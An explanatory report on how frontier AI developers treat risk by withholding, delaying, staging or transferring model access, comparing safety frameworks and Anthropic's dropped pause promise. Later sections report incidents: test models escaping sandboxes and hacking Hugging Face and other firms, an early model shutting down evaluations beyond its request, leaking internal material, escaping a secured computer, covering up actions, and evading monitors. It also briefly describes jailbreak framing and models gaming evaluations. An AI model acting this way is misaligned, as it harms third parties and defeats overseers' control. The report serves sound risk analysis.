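# Withholding, staging and transferring frontier AI capabilities to control risk

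## Ways of controlling a risk, applied to an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models and sell access to them for programming, research, writing and other uses. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or plan a biological attack. Developers, and sometimes governments, therefore control part of the risk by deciding who gets a capability and when. A company may keep a finished model to itself, postpone training the next one, or give a few selected users access before everyone else. It may also arrange for someone else to pay if harm follows, or leave the release decision to a government.

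Other industries faced choices like these long before AI developers did, and risk management has standard names for them. Those names need care when applied to a frontier model. Most AI risk standards date from when AI systems were narrower, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some emerging frontier safety practices fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

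### The steps of risk management

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) is the International Organization for Standardization's risk management standard for organisations of every kind. An organisation begins by setting criteria for how much risk it will take. It then assesses the risk, which means identifying what could happen, analysing how likely and how bad it would be, and comparing the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it by picking a measure, carrying it out, checking whether it worked and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk again. Monitoring and review continue throughout.

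US aviation and military handbooks use much the same sequence, in five or six steps. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Risk treatment is part of the manage function.

Several AI companies went through the whole sequence in 2025. They identified the possibility that a new model might help a novice develop a biological weapon, and they could not rule it out in tests before release. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the companies then released the models with additional safeguards. The standard lists of risk treatments include other options they could have chosen.

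### Three lists of treatments

ISO 31000 lists seven options for treating a risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter on the framework's functions, names four in half a sentence and doesn't define them. The FAA's *Operational Risk Management (ORM)* (2000), a handbook chapter from the US civil aviation regulator, lists a different set of seven. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management (RM) Guidelines and Tools* (2022) lists the same seven as the FAA chapter, with a definition and an example for each.

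| What one does about the risk | ISO | NIST | FAA and Department of the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the activity | "deciding not to start or continue with the activity" | avoiding | rejection, avoidance |
| Postpone it | no entry | no entry | delay |
| Move the risk to someone else | "sharing the risk" | transferring | transference |
| Make harm rarer or smaller | "removing the risk source", "changing the likelihood", "changing the consequences" | mitigating | reduction, spreading, compensation |
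| Live with it | "retaining the risk by informed decision", or taking more risk for the sake of an opportunity | accepting | a separate decision, after the controls |

ISO's companion vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, has fuller definitions. Risk treatment is a "process to modify risk". Avoidance is an "informed decision not to be involved in, or to withdraw from, an activity". Sharing is the "agreed distribution of risk with other parties", and retention is "acceptance of the potential benefit of gain, or burden of loss".

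The Air Force's definitions are more practical. A planner rejects a risk "if the overall costs of the risk exceed its mission benefits". Avoidance can be partial, as when a unit flies by day to escape the dangers of a night operation. Transference means giving the task to a unit or machine that is "better positioned, more survivable or more expendable", such as a remotely operated aircraft in place of a crewed one. Spreading means separating exposures by distance or time, so that one explosion does not destroy every aircraft on the field. Compensation means having a backup, such as a second aircraft sent at the same target. Reduction, in the narrow sense, means exposing fewer people or less equipment.

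Transferring a risk can mean several things. For ISO, it typically means a contract or an insurance policy under which another party bears part of the loss. For the Air Force, it means that another party does the dangerous job. A developer that leaves a release decision to a government is doing something different, closer to a principle in the FAA chapter that a manager who cannot bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level should pass the decision up the chain. None of these necessarily makes harm less likely. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, transferring a risk "shifts possible losses or costs to another entity" without changing the probability or severity. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both transfer and acceptance from mitigation for the same reason. ISO's definition of sharing also includes the word "agreed", which applies to an insurer that takes on a risk but not to a hospital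 whose network an attacker breaks into with the help of an AI model.

### Delay and avoidance

Only the aviation and Air Force list treats delay as a separate option, and even there it is barely distinct from avoidance. The Department of the Air Force notes under avoidance that avoiding a risk entirely "requires canceling or delaying the job, mission or operation". The U.S. Coast Guard classes delay as a form of avoidance. A later manual for air traffic services, FAA (2016), lists only control, avoidance, transfer and assumption, which means acceptance. NIST does not include delay among its response options but recommends it in practice. It advises that where a system poses unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed".

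A developer that delays an activity is avoiding it for a limited time, but the benefit of delay comes from a different source. Avoidance works because the activity does not take place. Once a delay ends, the activity goes ahead, so any lasting benefit has to come from something that happened in the meantime. The Air Force pamphlet gives three possibilities: new controls may become available, the situation may change so that people need to accept less risk, or the task may turn out to be unnecessary. Its example is a commander who postpones hazardous training for a mission that does not yet have final approval. If headquarters cancels the mission, nobody will have been hurt preparing for it.

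Delay is best understood as temporary avoidance of a risk. It is useful only if something lowers the risk in the meantime, because otherwise the same risk comes back later. The Air Force also requires that there be no deadline and no operational benefit in going faster. A commander can often meet this condition, but a company whose competitors are training their own models usually cannot, or at least does not think it can.

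### What a developer can still undo

The choice of treatment depends heavily on the model's stage of development. Development begins with pretraining, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Before pretraining starts, the developer can avoid the whole risk of that model by not training it. During pretraining, the developer can stop and delete the weights. It then loses the money and time it has spent, but its staff keep what they have learned about training such a model.

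Further training then makes the raw model usable. It teaches the model to follow instructions, improves it at tasks such as programming and builds in some of its safeguards. Developers save copies along the way and can return to an earlier one. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including using more computing power when the model answers. An assessment made at the end of pretraining can therefore be out of date a few months later, even if nobody outside the company has had access to the model.

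Internal deployment, the use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems, usually comes next. The developer can switch the model off quickly, but reversing what the model has done is slower, because many of the developer's programs may by then contain code the model wrote, including the programs that train its successor.

The developer may next give access to selected outside users, and then to anyone who pays or registers, which is general release. At either stage it can close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall what users already have, such as a working attack program, a list of software flaws, or a large collection of the model's answers, which another company can use to train its own model. Withdrawal also gets more expensive as customers build products on the model. The developer can telephone each of a few dozen vetted organisations, but not each of millions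 of users.

The last possible step is to publish the weights, and nobody can undo it. Until then, users have hosted access, which means the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can read or scan the requests, block some of them, and replace the model overnight. With open weights, anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use. The developer may take down the original, but the copies remain. Theft has the same effect, so even when a company keeps a model to itself, its ability to reverse decisions about access depends on how well it guards the weights.

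Which treatments are useful depends on the stage a model has reached. A developer can avoid the risk entirely only by not training the model or by deleting it afterwards. Withholding a finished model avoids the risks of outside use but not those of theft and internal deployment. The developer can delay before any step, but not once the weights are public. Insurance and contracts matter most once there are outside users, although a licence on a downloadable file is hard to enforce against someone the developer cannot identify. Staged release, in which a model reaches users group by group with a decision before each step, combines three treatments. It reduces exposure by admitting few people at first, spreads exposure over time, and delays access for everyone still waiting.

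### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Mitigation is possible at nearly every stage, and for AI models it mostly consists of safeguards: training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use. The Department of the Air Force ranks controls in an order that applies fairly well to AI models. Designing the hazard out ranks first, followed by safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training for the people involved. A developer at least partly designs a hazard out by removing texts on dangerous pathogens from the training data. Safety devices include further training that makes the model decline certain requests, and separate filter programs that scan requests and answers. Monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns serves as the warning device, and rules of use are the procedures.

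A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A user might present the request as a scene in a novel, or split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. The developer of a hosted model can keep responding to jailbreaks, since it can see some of the attempts and adjust its filters. A user with open weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because the filters on the developer's servers are gone and a modest amount of extra training can remove the model's tendency to refuse. The FAA chapter warns that redesigning equipment already in service is slow and expensive, and that the risk persists until the refit is complete. A developer can refit a hosted model in hours, but it cannot refit copies of open weights on other people's machines.

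### Residual risk

Only avoiding a risk entirely brings it to zero. Any other treatment leaves a residual risk, which ISO defines as the "risk remaining after risk treatment". The U.S. Coast Guard calculates the "expected value of the loss" by multiplying severity, probability and exposure. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. After general release, 200 people a year would try to use it for a break-in, each would have a 5% chance of success, and a successful break-in would cost its victim $2 million.

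| Treatment | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5% | $20 million |
| Insurance for the full loss | 200 | 5% | $20 million |
| Safeguards that stop nine in ten otherwise successful attempts | 200 | 0.5% | $2 million |
| Access for vetted users only | 10 | 5% | $1 million |
| Safeguards and vetting together | 10 | 0.5% | $100,000 |

The last column shows the residual risk under each treatment. Insurance leaves the risk to society unchanged, though it may protect the party that would otherwise have paid. A six-month delay would avoid $10 million of harm, after which harm would resume at $20 million a year, or at $2 million a year if the developer used the delay to build the safeguards in the third row. The figures also depend on how well the safeguards work. If a jailbreak that defeats them half the time became widespread, the chance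 of success would rise from 0.5% to 2.75%, and the residual risk of general release would rise from $2 million to $11 million.

Real developers do not have such numbers. The Department of the Air Force sorts hazards into probability bands, the lowest of which is less than one in a million over the life of a system. This makes sense for aircraft with decades of accident records, but a frontier model may have been in use for a few months. NIST cautions that failing to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

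An account of residual risk can also omit the victims. The NIST chapter on the four functions asks organisations to document residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". In the example above, the user is the attacker, and the people who lose money are neither acquirers nor users. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST includes affected individuals and communities among those exposed to residual risk, and that definition is the appropriate one for misuse of a frontier model.

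In the FAA chapter, residual risk consists of the risk that managers knowingly accept plus the risk they have not identified. There is reason to think the unidentified part is growing for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer whose tests find nothing alarming may therefore be underestimating the risk when it chooses how to treat it and judges how much remains.

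## Written thresholds for holding a model back

A developer's conditions for holding a model back appear in its safety framework, a published policy that links capability levels to required precautions. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

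### From a test result to a hold

The frameworks use an if-then rule. A developer describes a capability that would make severe harm much more likely, chooses tests for it, and names the precautions that a model with that capability would need. If the tests show that a model has the capability before the precautions are in place, the developer must stop until they are.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases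 a High model. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so OpenAI measures related skills. For one test, scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and invented three realistic mistakes for each. Twelve independent experts then tried to find and fix the mistakes. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if its refusals count as correct answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra crossed the threshold on three of four such tests, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology.

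The test thresholds for Critical biology are less firm. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for three of the four current tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them was difficult. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the four tests.

OpenAI doesn't hold a model back on a high test score alone. Staff compile the results in a report, and an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group weighs them with other evidence. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better prompts or connect the model to better tools. Another report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk.

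### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, decides whether to release a model and whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, decide together whether to go ahead. Under version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since 8 July, they then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The decision needs approval from both only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other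 companies' models already pose.

At both companies, an executive who is also responsible for revenue normally decides whether to hold a model back. The boards can intervene, but mostly after the decision has been made.

### How firm the commitments are

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Frameworks received between 0% (no mention) and 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency.

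Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For risk treatment, which covers precautions and monitoring, the median was 21% and the highest score was 41%, also Anthropic's. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that matched the best existing practice on every risk treatment criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by adopting their competitors' practices.

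Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in revisions, without clear justification. xAI, for example, included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

These scores measure documents, so a company scores well for a detailed policy it ignores and badly for a terse one, however careful its practices. The criteria also come from an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors, and SaferAI had helped write the third-ranked framework, from the Emirati company G42.

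Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50% on the commitment to halt development when precautions fall short, and no company scored higher. Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which included a promise to pause that the company has since dropped. The table below compares four companies. Its entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow Stelling and colleagues' reading of the 2025 versions of those companies' policies.

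| Company | Stopping training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Promises delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise "would strongly consider" a pause | Publishes a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Keeps its current protections against chemical and biological misuse; explains in regular reports whether benefits justify the risks |
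| OpenAI (April 2025) | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale use at High in cybersecurity, and throughout development at Critical | No release at High or above until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Scored 25% or less for its commitment to halt | Recommends levels of security for the weights; sets no acceptable level of risk from misaligned models | Lists measures it "may include" once a model crosses a misuse threshold |
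| Meta (2025) | Stops if mitigations fail, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Limits access to "a small number of experts" at the critical level | Reduces risk to "moderate levels", which it does not define |

OpenAI has the firmest wording on stopping, although it too makes an exception for competitors' conduct. Meta's promise is otherwise equally firm, but it covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack, so it doesn't apply if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. Google DeepMind gives unusually clear reasons for its security recommendations, which it ties to a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, but it leaves itself a lot of discretion on everything else.

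Wording of this kind has begun to matter in law. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to see how a company could violate a commitment that only says what it "may" do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has changed more than the rest of this comparison suggests. The 2023 version defined a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of precautions for models of a given capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's precautions in place before its models reached that level. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

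Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, greatly widened that exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own precautions. It would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its changelog repeats that commitment and lists eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but not the wider exception.

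Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise itself. The company justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if Anthropic paused while others continued. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

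The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing ASL-3 protections, which include security controls and filters against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, is now an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund also found that references to cyber operations had disappeared. The policy had never treated cyber as a formal category, only as a capability under assessment. It therefore did not require Anthropic's later decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software flaws, from general release.

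Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must assess the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. Neither document obliges the company to stop anything, but outsiders can read its account of a decision to go ahead with a dangerous model. Outside review is mandatory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report.

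Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, dated 2 April, clarified that the company might pause even when no written commitment applied. Later that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

Other revisions changed the thresholds. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that could replace a scarce, world-leading specialist on a well-funded team, and weapons that could cause at least as much damage as COVID-19. The revision made the required capability more specific and lowered the required damage.

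The threshold for automated research has been harder to define. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under Anthropic's July version, the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Because yearly gains multiply, if a normal year brings the equivalent of nine times more computing power, a year at double speed brings 81 times more.

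Anthropic added in July that a dramatic contribution from AI would not count if other factors held the overall pace steady. The requirement for outside review and the only delays that Anthropic still promises both depend on this threshold.

### Clauses about competitors

Those delays appear in Appendix A of the policy, which covers three situations. In one, Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

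If instead every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. Finally, if a competitor adopts a clearly better individual precaution at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless. A promise to hold back would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one it described when explaining why it dropped its earlier promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but warns that it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

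OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, apply by default. The company may adjust them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

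OpenAI can relax its requirements only after establishing that a competitor has been careless, while Anthropic's stricter rule applies only when Anthropic is confident that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. When nobody knows what the competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time, OpenAI's stricter rule stays in force and Anthropic's does not. But a competitor's careless release can lower OpenAI's requirements to just above the level of the most careless developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

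### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised precautions would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, and a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic finds the risk too high in a Risk Report but defends the release anyway. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will drop their promises without publishing anything in exchange.

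They changed their minds particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports add significant value and help compensate for the lost promise, even though both rely largely on Anthropic's own account. They also think that dropping the promise openly was better than either alternative. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but by its own account it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exit, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. They had never thought a pause likely anyway.

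Other critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Williams and Freund report that some people have lost trust in the company's commitments because it let them believe that the pause was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, acknowledges that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from implied promises to pause unilaterally. Part of his defence is that the ASL-3 protections took great effort and that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security on RAND's scale. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very burdensome precautions or a pause.

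The critics have a strong case about the 2023 text, which gave Anthropic almost no way out of its promise. From October 2024 the promise was conditional, and a careful reader could have known that, but Anthropic did little to correct the common impression. Its argument about incentives is a better defence than its argument about competition, because the 2024 text already made an exception for careless competitors. Removing a promise that Anthropic did not expect to keep was an improvement if the aim was honesty about what it would do, but it also removed something that outsiders could have held against the company.

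Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have offered more in return. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's consent before it deployed any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on what competitors did. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

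### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

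On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

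A separate incident added to the pressure. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI had responded by pausing some training for two weeks.

After further testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected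 operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also placed tempting targets around very difficult tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a smaller group.

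The threshold led OpenAI to delay work, encrypt saved copies of the model and extend its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI followed its framework. It halted part of the development, but the framework doesn't mention partial halts. OpenAI could answer that the work it allowed to continue already met the new controls, and that the framework only requires it to specify such controls. But the 2025 framework describes security in detail only for High models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 18 August the company was still rewriting it, so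 OpenAI was working out the standard during the same weeks in which it judged Astra against it.

OpenAI also had not said in advance how often a safeguard may fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework wasn't much of a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had set a measurable limit on safeguard failures, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement on 59%, but no published figure shows whether it is enough for a Critical model, even with OpenAI's additional filters.

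Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed both findings in the system card and released the model, citing other tests in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

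## Keeping a model inside the company

OpenAI released Astra less than a month after announcing that it might have critical cyber abilities. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview announced in April 2026 that the company would not make the model generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work. The company has kept a later model entirely internal. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it heavily, and Anthropic has no plans to release it.

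Withholding means making a finished model available only inside the company that built it. The model keeps all its capabilities, and the company's staff and software go on using them. Withholding differs from not training the model, which leaves nothing to use, study or steal, and from removing a capability, after which the company can release the rest of the model. It also goes further than hosted access, which withholds only the weights.

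A company may also have ordinary reasons for not releasing a model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies just from knowing the model is unreleased.

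### The argument for withholding

The argument for keeping a model inside the company is that outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot reach, while the company can study it and build safeguards. The company can still release the model if it later decides it was too cautious, but it can't undo the harm from releasing too early. By this reasoning, a developer that is unsure about a model should keep it inside.

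Keeping a model inside the company largely prevents misuse by outside users, who can't jailbreak a model they can't send requests to. The company also doesn't need filters good enough to stop millions of strangers. But withholding the model doesn't address theft, misuse by the company's own staff, or harm the model causes by itself while the company is testing or using it.

### The Hugging Face incident

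In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. The models escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's first account, reported by Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, they were looking for secret information that would help them with the test.

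Between 11 and 13 July the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*. They also gained full control of at least one production server. OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model that it had used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

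Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says its models had already used an internal system in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July.

OpenAI also found that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An unreleased model may therefore run with less protection than a released one, because the company tests it without safeguards and has no outside users to guard against. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) listed differences in configuration, privileged access to company systems and high-stakes uses among the features that set internal deployment apart.

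Withholding the research model did not remove the risk of testing it. OpenAI could have lowered that risk with better isolation and monitoring, or avoided it by not building the model. But the incident does not show that releasing the model would have been safer. A developer has to test a model before deciding whether to release it, so the same accident could have happened with a model that was about to go on sale. After a release, customers could also have directed the model at targets on purpose.

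Other companies had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several that became public between July and September. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Meta's Muse hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access. Some of the tests may have involved models that the companies meant to sell, but in each case the harm came from the developer's side. Thezvi pointed out that Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review past runs.

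OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and tightened their controls. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes moving the company's riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and asking unreleased models to try to break out, so it could repair the weaknesses they found. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

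### What a 24-hour review missed

When a company withholds a model to study it, the benefit depends on how much it can learn before relying on the model. Anthropic had previously allowed internal use as soon as a model version passed the tests run during training. Before most of its staff began using Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour review for the first time, because it worried that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, might damage the company's systems.

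During those 24 hours only a small testing group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of the internal tools that let a model act on its own. A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers to see how the model responded. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff got access on 24 February.

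Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When asked to stop a single evaluation, one version shut down every similar evaluation running at the company, despite warnings to be careful. Another published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In a separate test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and message a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

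The review had missed the most worrying behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them. It blamed the short testing window, which encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and the difficulty of simulating the long working sessions in which the problems appeared. The small testing group also used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff later did.

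Rare behaviour is hard to find in a short test. If each session has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaviour, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is one in a million, they need about three million. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than one in a million sessions with its programming tool. A day of testing would probably miss behaviour that rare, but a company whose staff use the model all day may well run into it.

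The episode supports part of the argument for withholding. Anthropic discovered the problems through its own use, adjusted the training several times and reported that the final version was much better. If it had sold the first version immediately, customers would have discovered the problems. But Anthropic learned about the model by exposing its own systems to it, and some internal material ended up on the public internet. Although the final version was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released by nearly every measure, Anthropic thought it likely posed the greatest alignment risk, because it was more capable and staff gave it more freedom.

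Models also become harder to study as they improve. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

### What a company can't take back

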